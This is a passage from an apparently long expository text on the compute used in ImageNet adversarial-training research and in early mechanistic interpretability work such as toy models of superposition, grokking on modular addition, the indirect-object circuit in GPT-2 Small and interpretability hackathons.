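The number of repeats has to be a compromise, because more repeats mean fewer passes through the data. With ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 2, robust accuracy was 36.3% for two repeats, 43.4% for four and 40.0% for eight. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 71.2% with two repeats to 58.1% with eight. Each run took about 50 hours on four P100s, or roughly 200 GPU-hours.

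Wong and colleagues went back to the one-step attack that had failed in 2016, but started it from a random point within the budget instead of from the unaltered image. Their program then takes one gradient step of 1.25 times ε, pulls back any pixel that has moved outside the budget, and updates the network. This takes two forward and two backward passes per batch, so an epoch takes about twice as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training. The method saves time because it needs only 15 epochs, whereas the "free" run did as many updates as 92 ordinary epochs. Training took 12.1 hours on four consumer RTX 2080 Ti cards, or about 49 GPU-hours. The "free" method took 52.2 hours when Wong and colleagues ran it on the same machine.

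Part of the speed came from general tricks that other people had developed in a public competition for fast training. The tricks were to raise and then lower the size of the parameter updates over the run, do some of the arithmetic at lower precision, and use shrunken images in the first epochs. Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, all on one RTX 2080 Ti, suggest that tricks like these mattered more than the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues' original seven-step code took 4,966 minutes, about three and a half days. With a different network and the first two tricks, the seven-step method reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and the one-step method reached it in 6.3. The two tricks took only a few extra lines of code, and a newcomer who knew about them could have saved more time than by buying several more cards.

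The third method reuses old attacks. Standard adversarial training discards its adversarial examples after each epoch and starts again from the original images. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that a network changes so little between epochs that most of the old examples still fool it. They saved the change to each image and started the next epoch's attack from there. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs produced as strong an attack as about 12 steps of PGD from scratch.

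Reusing saved changes from one epoch to the next raised two problems. First, training programs usually crop and flip images at random, so a saved change no longer lines up with the image in the next epoch. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues reversed the cropping and flipping before saving the change. Without this correction, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.6% instead of 51.0%. Second, the network changes quickly early in training, which makes the first saved changes useless later, so the program clears them at regular intervals. On ImageNet, the team used two attack steps per epoch for 20 epochs. Training took 97 hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti, about as long as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training had taken on one card in 2017.

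The table shows the resources the university teams used for their runs. All the teams trained ResNet-50, and the attacker could aim for any wrong label.

| Method | Hardware | Hours | GPU-hours | Robust accuracy, ε = 2 | Robust accuracy, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step PGD, Shafahi and colleagues | 4 P100s | 174 | 696 | not reported | 36.3% |
| "Free", Shafahi and colleagues | 4 P100s | 50 | 201 | 43.4% | 31.8% |
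| "Free", rerun by Wong and colleagues | 4 RTX 2080 Tis | 52 | 209 | 43.3% | 31.1% |
| One step, random start, Wong and colleagues | 4 RTX 2080 Tis | 12 | 49 | 43.4% | 30.2% |
| Reused attacks, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues | 1 RTX 2080 Ti | 97 | 97 | 43.5% | not reported |

### Why the savings look larger than they were

Xie and colleagues used 4,864 GPU-hours to train a robust ImageNet classifier, about 100 times the 49 that Wong and colleagues used. This ratio is not a like-for-like measure of how much the required compute fell, because the cluster teams defended against changes of up to 16 per pixel and the university teams mostly against changes of 2 or 4.

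The larger budget takes more attack steps. If each step moves a pixel by 1, as in Xie and colleagues' training, an attack needs at least 16 steps to reach the edge of a budget of 16 from the original image, but only two for a budget of 2. Kurakin and colleagues used a similar rule in their tests, which gives 20 steps for a budget of 16 and two or three for a budget of 2. So some of the saving came from choosing a smaller budget rather than from a new method.

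The cluster runs used targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong label and pushes the network towards it, while the university teams used untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. ImageNet has many similar labels, such as dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can often succeed by making the network mistake one breed for another. Kannan and colleagues thought such mistakes were not very meaningful and reported only targeted results. Shafahi and colleagues considered untargeted attacks important to defend against and harder to resist, and said that researchers usually chose smaller budgets for this reason.

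Two ResNet-50 results show how much it can matter whether an attack is targeted. Balaji and colleagues' standard adversarially trained network classified 51.0% of ordinary images correctly, and a targeted attack with a budget of 4 lowered this by only 0.1 points. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" network fell from 60.2% to 31.8% under an untargeted attack with the same budget. The first network had trained against a budget of 16 and the second against 4, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap is large enough that targeted and untargeted scores don't belong in the same ranking. Nearly identical scores can also come from very different attacks. Xie and colleagues' best network kept 42.6% accuracy under a 2,000-step targeted attack with a budget of 16, while the "free" network kept 43.4% under a 100-step untargeted attack with a budget of 2.

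The fairest estimates of the time saved come from teams that ran two methods on the same machine. Shafahi and colleagues found that "free" training took 29% as long as two-step PGD and lost 4.5 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 4. Using "free" training on ResNet-152 recovered nearly all of that loss. It took about 2.4 times as long as on ResNet-50, which was still less than the two-step run. Wong and colleagues then cut the "free" method's time by a factor of more than four, with no loss of accuracy at a budget of 2 and a loss of about one point at a budget of 4. Together these changes make adversarial training roughly 15 times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

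Multi-step attacks still gave better results for anyone with enough compute to use them. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' one-step method reached 46.1% robust accuracy after 12 minutes of training. With the same speed-ups, the seven-step method reached 50.7% in 69 minutes.

None of the three university teams trained against targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16, so newcomers still had no low-compute way to compete with Xie and colleagues on their own test. Newcomers benefited instead when other researchers came to accept smaller budgets. By 2023, leading work on ImageNet reported results for a budget of 4 and included untargeted attacks, which was much closer to the university teams' work than to the cluster runs. The compute required may be one reason for the change, but Shafahi and colleagues' argument about the difficulty of untargeted attacks would have been a reason to use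 smaller budgets anyway.

Some ImageNet studies needed a lot of compute even when each training run needed little. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) studied how well an attack made for one network works on a target network when the attacker has only some of the target's training images and labels. They trained pairs of networks for 25 combinations of shared images and shared labels, and repeated everything five times. On CIFAR-100, training the networks took about 313 GPU-hours. Their most demanding attack, which averages many gradients at every step, took about 3,700 more.

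To save time, Richards and colleagues used Wong and colleagues' one-step method whenever they needed robust networks. They still estimated that the full study would take about 40,000 GPU-hours on ImageNet, which they called "simply beyond our resources and financial means", and they ran a small part of it once. The team included people from NVIDIA and from Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting firm, so students were not the only researchers short of compute. The estimate covers hundreds of networks and the attacks on them, so it is a poor guide to the compute needed for a single robust classifier.

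### When one-step training suddenly fails

Wong and colleagues' method needs carefully chosen settings. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, a step size of 10 from a random start gave 46.1% robust accuracy. A step size of 16 gave zero, as did a step size of 8 from the unaltered image.

This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, happens partway through training, within a couple of epochs. The network becomes very good at resisting the one-step attack, while its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on its training images. A researcher who tracks only accuracy against the one-step attack sees it improve and misses the failure.

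Wong and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of changes the network is trained on. One full step from the unaltered image moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, so the network learns to resist changes of that size but never trains on smaller ones. When they attacked a network that had failed in this way, PGD tended to find changes smaller than ε. A random start adds these smaller changes to training, as long as the step afterwards isn't so large that it pushes every pixel back to the limit of ε.

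A researcher who knows to look for this failure can detect it easily. At the end of each epoch, the researcher runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stops training if accuracy has collapsed. The network from just before the collapse is usable but weaker. With early stopping, training with a step of 16 reached 40.4% robust accuracy, and training that started from the unaltered image reached 38.9%.

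Kurakin and colleagues, who trained on 50 machines in 2016, may have had a similar problem, since they also started their attacks from the unaltered image. Their large perturbation budget doesn't explain the poor result. Even at a budget of 2, their network classified only 30.0% of images correctly under an untargeted attack with a few steps, compared with 31.4% for an ordinary network. They also found that some networks scored higher on attacked images than on ordinary ones, an effect they named label leaking. The one-step attack uses the correct label to decide how to change the image, and the network had learned to infer the label from the change. They recommended one-step attacks that don't use the correct label, which stopped the leaking but left the networks weak against multi-step attacks. If Wong and colleagues are right about the cause, a different starting point would have helped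 Kurakin and colleagues more than additional machines.

The results of one-step training could also depend on chance. An earlier group had tried it with a random start, but with a narrower range of starting points and a smaller step than Wong and colleagues used. When Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with the earlier version, changing only the random seed, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some networks were fairly robust and others had almost no robustness. Their own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation below one point. A researcher with enough compute for only one run of the earlier version might have published a good result that nobody could repeat, or given up on an idea that needed only a small correction.

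### Published models and longer runs

In 2018, Zheng, Chen and Ren knew of no public ImageNet model trained with PGD. Wong and colleagues released their trained networks along with their code, and by 2021 RobustBench offered six ImageNet models that people with little hardware could attack or study.

Researchers also used published models as a starting point for better ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) began with ordinary classifiers, many of them trained and put online by other people, and made them robust with two-step adversarial training at a budget of 4. They tested two modern designs in detail, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT). ConvNeXt is an updated relative of ResNet. A ViT cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a small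 version of each as Singh and colleagues added improvements one by one.

| Training recipe | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| Ordinary trained classifier as the starting point | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| Heavier random distortion of the training images | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Starting from an existing ordinary classifier added 4.5 points for ConvNeXt and 7.3 for the ViT, while training for six times as long added 2.1 and 4.8. Training the ordinary classifier also took compute, but a newcomer can download one, so the larger gain required less compute from them.

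Starting from a trained classifier also made it possible to distort the training images more heavily, by blending them with each other or erasing parts of them. Earlier researchers had found that this could make adversarial training collapse, and training failed when Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting parameters. When they started from a trained classifier instead, it worked from the first epoch.

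Singh and colleagues also changed the first stage of each network. The standard ConvNeXt and ViT begin by cutting the image into separate patches, which the team replaced with a few layers that shrink the image gradually. This raised the ViT's robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% and ConvNeXt's from 48.6% to 49.5%. No one had published ordinary classifiers with the new first stage, so the team had to train them for 100 epochs before starting adversarial training. Their best small network reached 50.2% and their best large one 56.3%. Three years earlier, Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 had reached 30.2% at the same perturbation budget on a weaker test.

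The runs with the best results again used far more computation than the smallest runs. A 300-epoch run with two attack steps processes each training image about 900 times. By the same count, Wong and colleagues' run processed each image 30 times, and Xie and colleagues' runs about 3,400 times. Singh and colleagues said their computing budget was too small to include two more types of network they had wanted. They published their code and robust models, and showed that further training could adapt the models to a perturbation budget of 8 or to other datasets. Researchers with less hardware could therefore start from a network that was already robust.

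## Interpretability on toy models and small transformers, 2020 to 2023

Interpretability researchers moved to smaller networks over this period, while robustness researchers moved up from small images to ImageNet. In 2020 interpretability researchers studied a full-size image classifier. In 2021 they turned to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but used versions with only one or two layers. In 2022 they turned to toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial tasks so that people can fully understand how they work. Anyone with a laptop could train a toy model, and most of the effort went into working out what it had learned.

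### From an image classifier to two-layer transformers

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the classifier that misclassified the altered panda as a gibbon. They argued that most of its neurons respond to recognisable features, and that the weights between features form circuits, small groups of connected features that carry out a calculation people can understand. In one family of neurons, each neuron detects curves at a different angle. A curve detector has strong positive weights from simpler detectors at similar angles in earlier layers, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors at opposite angles.

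The team offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. For the most demanding kind, they set the weights by hand, using only the proposed explanation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the handmade neurons responded to curves of many sizes and angles in roughly the same way as the originals.

This work needed little compute because InceptionV1 was already trained. One of the seven checks adjusts an image by gradient steps until a chosen neuron fires strongly, which is nearly the same calculation as PGD with a different goal. People's time was the scarce resource. Olah and colleagues report "thousands of hours" spent on individual neurons, and four people at OpenAI built software tools for the project.

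Some neurons were also hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. InceptionV1 had a dedicated car detector in one layer, but the next layer spread the car information across neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

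In 2021 a team at Anthropic that included Olah applied the same approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They simplified the transformer to at most two layers and kept only its attention heads, which move information from one piece of text to another. Their best-known finding was the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the circuit uses one head in each layer. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model processes as "D", "urs" and "ley", and later another "D". The head in the first layer marks each piece of text with the piece before it, so "urs" is marked with "D". At the second "D", the head in the second layer finds the piece marked with "D", which is "urs", and raises its score as the next prediction.

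Two-layer models take far less time to analyse than InceptionV1, but researchers still had to train them on a large body of text. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the Anthropic project, removed that requirement in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. He trained a two-layer transformer on random numbers in which one stretch repeats, and an induction circuit still formed, so a newcomer could watch it develop without any text.

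### The toy model of superposition

Nobody could check the idea of superposition directly in InceptionV1, because nobody knew the true list of features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by inventing the features. Their network receives a list of *n* numbers, compresses it to a shorter list of *m* numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

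$$h = Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

- *x* is the input, and each of its *n* entries is one feature. An entry is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
- *W* is a grid of weights with one column per feature, and *b* is a list of constants. Training adjusts both.
- *h* is the compressed version, with *m* entries.
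- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.
- *L* is the loss. The importance *I*ᵢ says how much an error on feature *i* counts.

In the main experiment, *n* is 20, *m* is 5, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network has 120 parameters.

Without the ReLU, the network always stores only the five most important of the twenty features. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are always present, but it stores more than five as they become rarer. It fits them in by using directions that are not at right angles, so the features overlap slightly. At first, less important features form pairs that point in opposite directions, and as features become rarer still, they form more complicated shapes. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved the same way.

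An example with two features compressed into one number shows why this works. The first feature has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. If the input is (0.8, 0), the compressed value is 0.8, and multiplying it by each weight gives (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU removes the false −0.8, so the network recovers the input exactly. If both features are present, say (0.8, 0.5), the compressed value is 0.3 and the network returns (0.3, 0), which is badly wrong. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in only one input in 10,000. The network can therefore represent a second feature with little added error, provided that features are rare and a ReLU removes the interference.

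Elhage and colleagues published a notebook for Google Colab, a free online service, that reproduces several of the results in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A reader later rebuilt every plot in the paper and published the code as an online companion in 2024. Another reader's web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, lets users choose settings for the 20-feature network from menus and start training with a button.

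The experiment proves that superposition can happen in a trained network, but not how much of it happens in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over. The experiment still changed what other researchers did, because studying neurons one at a time will not find features that overlap. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to address this problem. Well-funded companies also kept using toy models. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used them to study an obstacle that Anthropic had met in its work on large models.

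### A transformer that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives this period's most complete account of a small transformer. The network learned addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 70 + 50 is 120, so the answer is 7.

The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It represents each number as 128 values and has about 227,000 parameters, roughly 1/550 as many as GPT-2 Small. Its input is three symbols, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and it outputs a score for each possible answer from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The team trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 steps, each using the full training set.

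The network memorised the training questions within about 1,400 steps but kept failing the test questions. After around 10,000 steps, its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

They found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles. With a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes a rotation of *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means combining two rotations, and the wrapping comes free because a full turn returns to the start. The calculation has four steps:

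1. The network looks up the sine and cosine of the angles for *a* and *b*.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together, which gives the sine and cosine of the combined angle.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights rotate back by the angle for *c*. If *c* is correct, the result is no rotation at all, and the cosine has its highest value, 1.
4. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the cosines.

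In symbols, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and a constant $\alpha_k$ for the strength of each frequency:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

A single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two frequencies rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961), but scores −0.56 at frequency 52. Only the correct answer scores high at all five frequencies.

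The team first noticed that nearly everything inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as *a* and *b* increased. They then used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only a few frequencies were strong. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. The equation above for the scores, with five fitted constants, explained 95% of the variation in the network's output.

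The waves could still have been a by-product of some other method, so the team tested this with ablation, which means removing part of a network's calculation and measuring how much worse it performs. According to the rotation account, the output depends on ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies.

| Change to the calculation | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
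| Remove everything in the output except the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Give every answer the same score, for comparison | 4.73 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing. When the team removed everything else, it did slightly better than the full network, probably because they had removed noise. Together, the two tests show that the rotation method is both necessary and nearly sufficient for the network's success. Four more networks with different random starting points showed the same pattern, though each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

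Ablation also explained the sudden jump in test accuracy. The team tested saved copies of the network to measure how well it did with only the key frequencies and how badly it did without them. Both measures began to change at about step 1,400, so the rotation method was developing for thousands of steps while test accuracy looked flat. The jump came only at the end, after weight decay, a setting that penalises large parameters, had removed the memorised answers.

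Others have since repeated the experiment. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* reports memorisation by step 136 and 90% test accuracy at step 10,017. Two of its runs with identical code, data and random seed ended with different frequencies, four in one and five in the other, because GPUs add numbers in a slightly different order each time. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method "clock", found that some networks use a second method, which they named "pizza", and showed that one network can use several methods side by side. The explanation by Nanda and colleagues is therefore very well supported for the networks they tested, but it doesn't apply to every transformer that learns addition.

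### How much computation the two fields used

The ImageNet run by Xie and colleagues on 128 V100s was much larger than the modular addition run, and the figures below compare the two in FLOP. They are this reference's own estimates, accurate to within a factor of about two.

For modular addition:

1. At two FLOP per parameter for each symbol, a forward pass with 227,000 parameters and three symbols takes 1.4 million FLOP.
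2. Adding the backward pass triples this to 4.1 million for training on one example.
3. The run used 3,830 examples at each of 40,000 steps, or 153 million in total.
4. The product is about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Checking the test questions after every step would add up to 80%.

For the 101-layer ImageNet classifier:

1. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced this network, gives 7.6 billion multiply-and-add operations for one image. At two FLOP each, a forward pass takes 15.2 billion.
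2. With 30 attack steps at two forward passes each and a parameter update at three, each image takes as much as 63 forward passes, or about 960 billion FLOP.
3. The run used 1.28 million images for 110 epochs, or 141 million in total.
4. The product is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The second estimate fits the reported training time. It implies that each of the 128 V100s averaged 7.7 trillion FLOP per second over 38 hours, about half the chip's rated single-precision speed.

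The ImageNet run therefore took roughly 200,000 times as much computation. 575-lab completed the modular addition run in about 21 minutes on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU, and in roughly three hours without a GPU. The three-hour run averaged about 60 billion FLOP per second, which an ordinary laptop can reach. At that speed, the ImageNet run would take about 70 years.

Most of this gap comes from the computation needed for each forward pass. The two runs processed nearly the same number of examples, but a forward pass through the ImageNet classifier took about 11,000 times as much computation as one through the small transformer. The attack multiplied the work on each example by a further factor of 21. Even without the attack, ImageNet training would have required far too much computation for a laptop.

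This comparison sets some of the least demanding work in interpretability against some of the most demanding in robustness. Robustness researchers also ran small experiments, and the fairest match for a toy model is adversarial training on MNIST digits. Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 neurons. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the filters' size and padding, which imply 28 million FLOP for a forward pass. With 40 attack steps, training on one image takes 83 times that, or 2.3 billion FLOP. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes PGD training on MNIST with 200,000 updates of 64 images each. A run of that length would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

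| Experiment | Estimated FLOP | Relative to modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition toy model, 20 features, assuming 10 million examples | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00002 |
| 12,000 patching passes through GPT-2 Small | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.05 |
| Transformer trained on addition modulo 113 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 100-step attack on 1,000 images, downloaded ResNet-101 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| Adversarial training on MNIST, 40 attack steps | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 50 |
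| One-step adversarial training on ImageNet, ResNet-50, 15 epochs | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| 30-step adversarial training on ImageNet, ResNet-101, 110 epochs | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 |

On MNIST the gap shrinks from 200,000 to about 50, and it depends heavily on the length of training. Stopping after ten passes through the digits would reduce it to about two. At the speed Johnson and Rim measured on a consumer graphics card, even the long run would finish in under seven hours. A newcomer with one graphics card could do either experiment overnight. Mądry and colleagues' *MNIST Challenge* offered attackers public code and a leaderboard.

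Robustness researchers could not shrink their networks as far as interpretability researchers, for whom a smaller network was usually an advantage because there was less to explain. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD attacks, the networks gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training worked on them.

The fields differed more in what they accepted as a result. ICLR published the modular addition paper, whose main network fits easily on a laptop, while the main robustness leaderboard did not include MNIST by 2021. A defence is a claim that a classifier will perform well, so readers want to see it perform on realistic images. An explanation can be complete for one small network, and readers in a young field found that interesting in itself. Interpretability had the same problem of scale. Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis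 took a lot of manual effort and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task, but reviewers did not require them to solve the scaling problem before publication.

### Activation patching and the indirect object circuit

GPT-2 Small let researchers test their methods on a model that had learned real language. OpenAI put it online in 2019, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. The best-known study of it, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), examined how the model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues did the work mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

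Activation patching suits a question like this because a small edit reverses the answer. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the correct continuation becomes "John", and almost everything else about the sentence stays the same. The researcher measures *D*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which is positive for the original sentence and negative for the edited one. Then the researcher runs the edited sentence again with one activation copied in from the original and calculates how far *D* moves back:

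$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{edited}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{edited}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the activation made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it restored the original answer by itself. Patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads for 100 pairs of sentences would take about 15 minutes at the laptop speed used above.

The result is a map of which heads matter, but not of how they work together. Wang and colleagues therefore used a finer version called path patching, which changes what one head passes to one later component and leaves its other connections alone. Working backwards from the output, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Its core has three steps:

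1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has already appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary" to the output.

Induction heads, which researchers had first found in two-layer transformers, helped with the first step. The study also showed that simple ablation can mislead. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, other heads that had done little until then took over their function, so a researcher who saw only a small drop in performance could have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in several ways and reported that it explained most of the behaviour but left gaps.

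The circuit covers one type of sentence in one small model. Finding it took far more judgement than computation, because someone had to choose a behaviour narrow enough to study, find an edit that changed only the relevant fact, choose a measure, and notice the backup heads.

### TransformerLens

In 2020 the OpenAI team had to build its own tools before it could study circuits at scale. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free Python library, so that others would not have to. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced him as an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field.

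TransformerLens keeps the intermediate values that ordinary machine-learning code discards after computing a model's final output. It loads GPT-2 Small and similar models in one line of code, gives every internal value a standard name, and lets the user attach a short function that reads or changes a value while the model runs. This makes activation patching possible in a few lines of code, without rewriting the model. Its main limitation was that models had to be adapted to it by hand, which later led Dumas to build *nnterp*.

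*Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) shows how little code a replication required. Balcells used ten settings to define the modulo-113 addition transformer in the library, then downloaded checkpoints from a complete training run instead of training the model. One command ran all 12,769 input pairs through the network and stored every internal value. The remaining work was plotting and analysis.

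### What a beginner had to know

Nanda and a co-author of the modular addition paper wrote down the entry requirements. Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, list the following:

- **Linear algebra.** The beginner needs to understand vectors, bases and changes of basis thoroughly, and to see a matrix as a map from one space to another. Eigenvalues and singular value decomposition are useful extras.
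- **Probability and calculus.** The basics are enough, including distributions, likelihood, gradients and the chain rule.
- **Python.** The guide recommends beginner's books and about the first third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy, a library for working with grids of numbers.
- **PyTorch.** This is the standard library for neural networks. The suggested goal is to fit a straight line to data on a GPU in a free Colab notebook.
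- **Tensor operations.** Most beginners' errors come from rearranging and multiplying large grids of numbers, so the guide strongly recommends two tools that make this safer, einops and einsum.
- **Transformers.** The beginner should understand every moving part. The test is to write a working GPT-2 from an outline, with automatic checks on each piece.

Much of this list would be equally useful to a robustness researcher, since PGD requires gradients, the chain rule and PyTorch. The main extra requirement for interpretability is a close knowledge of the transformer. Nanda and Smith thought most people greatly overestimated how much they needed to know, and advised them to start research as soon as they had these basics.

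The list covers what a person needs to run experiments, but the modular addition work required more. It used Fourier transforms, which are not on the list, although the more general idea of a change of basis is. Balcells and a partner attempted the replication after working through most of a structured course in the subject, and still found it a step up in difficulty. The hardest idea for Balcells was to arrange a neuron's 12,769 values in a square, with *a* along one side and *b* along the other. A computer does this instantly, but someone has to think of it. The values look like noise in a single line, and arranging them in a square makes the waves easy to see.

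Nanda had the advantage of experience. He writes in *Interlude*, a post on his blog, that he did the first version of the work on his own, a few months after leaving Anthropic. In the paper, he says the project would not have happened without the mentorship he received at Anthropic.

Later projects of this kind could require more mathematics but no more hardware. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied a wider class of operations, such as combining rearrangements of a set of objects, in the same type of one-layer transformer. Ordinary Fourier transforms work only for modular addition, so the researchers needed representation theory, a branch of algebra that many mathematics students never study.

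## Who entered interpretability and how soon they had results, 2022 to 2025

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, said the number of people working on mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful in 2020 to hundreds. Some newcomers had a first finding after a weekend, and some wrote a conference paper within six months of starting.

### The "an" neuron

In early 2023 Apart Research, an organisation that runs short AI safety competitions, held a 48-hour hackathon on interpretability. One team asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the next word, which GPT-2 has not yet written because it writes one word at a time.

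The team first needed a prompt that made the model write "an", which turned out to be surprisingly hard. They gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has about 774 million parameters. Their successful prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and went on, "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", it preferred "a". That gave them a matched pair for activation patching, and they worked inwards from there:

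1. They read off the model's preference between the two articles after each layer. It jumped towards "an" at layer 31.
2. They ran the lemon prompt and copied in activations from the apple prompt, one layer at a time. The neurons of layer 31 restored 49% of the difference between the scores for "an" and "a".
3. They repeated this for each neuron in that layer. Neuron 892 restored 50% by itself, so the rest of the layer added nothing useful.
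4. They ran about 10 million pieces of varied text through the model. The more active neuron 892 was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction.
5. They compared the neuron's output weights with the model's internal representation of "an". No other neuron in the model matched "an" as closely.

The fourth step was important because the patching had used only one pair of prompts. It also took the most computation, about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly 26 times as much as the modular addition run. A P100 would need 26 minutes at peak speed and perhaps an hour or two in practice. Patching all 5,120 neurons in layer 31 took about a hundredth as much computation. The GPU in a free online notebook could run both.

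After the hackathon, the team tried to find other single-word neurons from the weights alone. Their first candidate, a neuron for "though", also predicted "however", and its activity did not reliably indicate either word. They then kept only pairs in which the neuron and the word were each other's best match. In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activity was strongly related to the model's prediction.

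The team published the work online with their code. One reader asked in the comments whether they had tried many simple questions and reported the one that worked. The team replied that "a" versus "an" was the first thing they had looked at. They also acknowledged that they had not explained how the model works out which article it needs.

The project relied on TransformerLens, a ready-made text sample, and a website that shows which texts most activate each GPT-2 neuron. Nanda had made all three and also commented on the write-up. A team that had to build these tools first would probably have needed more than two days.

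### From hackathon projects to papers

An earlier hackathon in the same series, in November 2022, had 147 sign-ups. About 70 people, roughly half, submitted 25 projects. Two of the four winning projects led to papers in 2023.

Alex Foote wrote a program to show what a neuron responds to. It took a text that strongly activated the neuron, removed words until only the essential ones remained, and then swapped in similar words to see which changes stopped the neuron from activating. Nanda, one of the judges, praised the idea but noticed that the program mistakenly edited words after the one where the neuron activated. Those edits reveal nothing, because a GPT-style model processes text from left to right and a neuron's activity at one word can't depend on later words. Foote developed the method further with Nanda and people from Apart Research, and presented it at an ICLR workshop.

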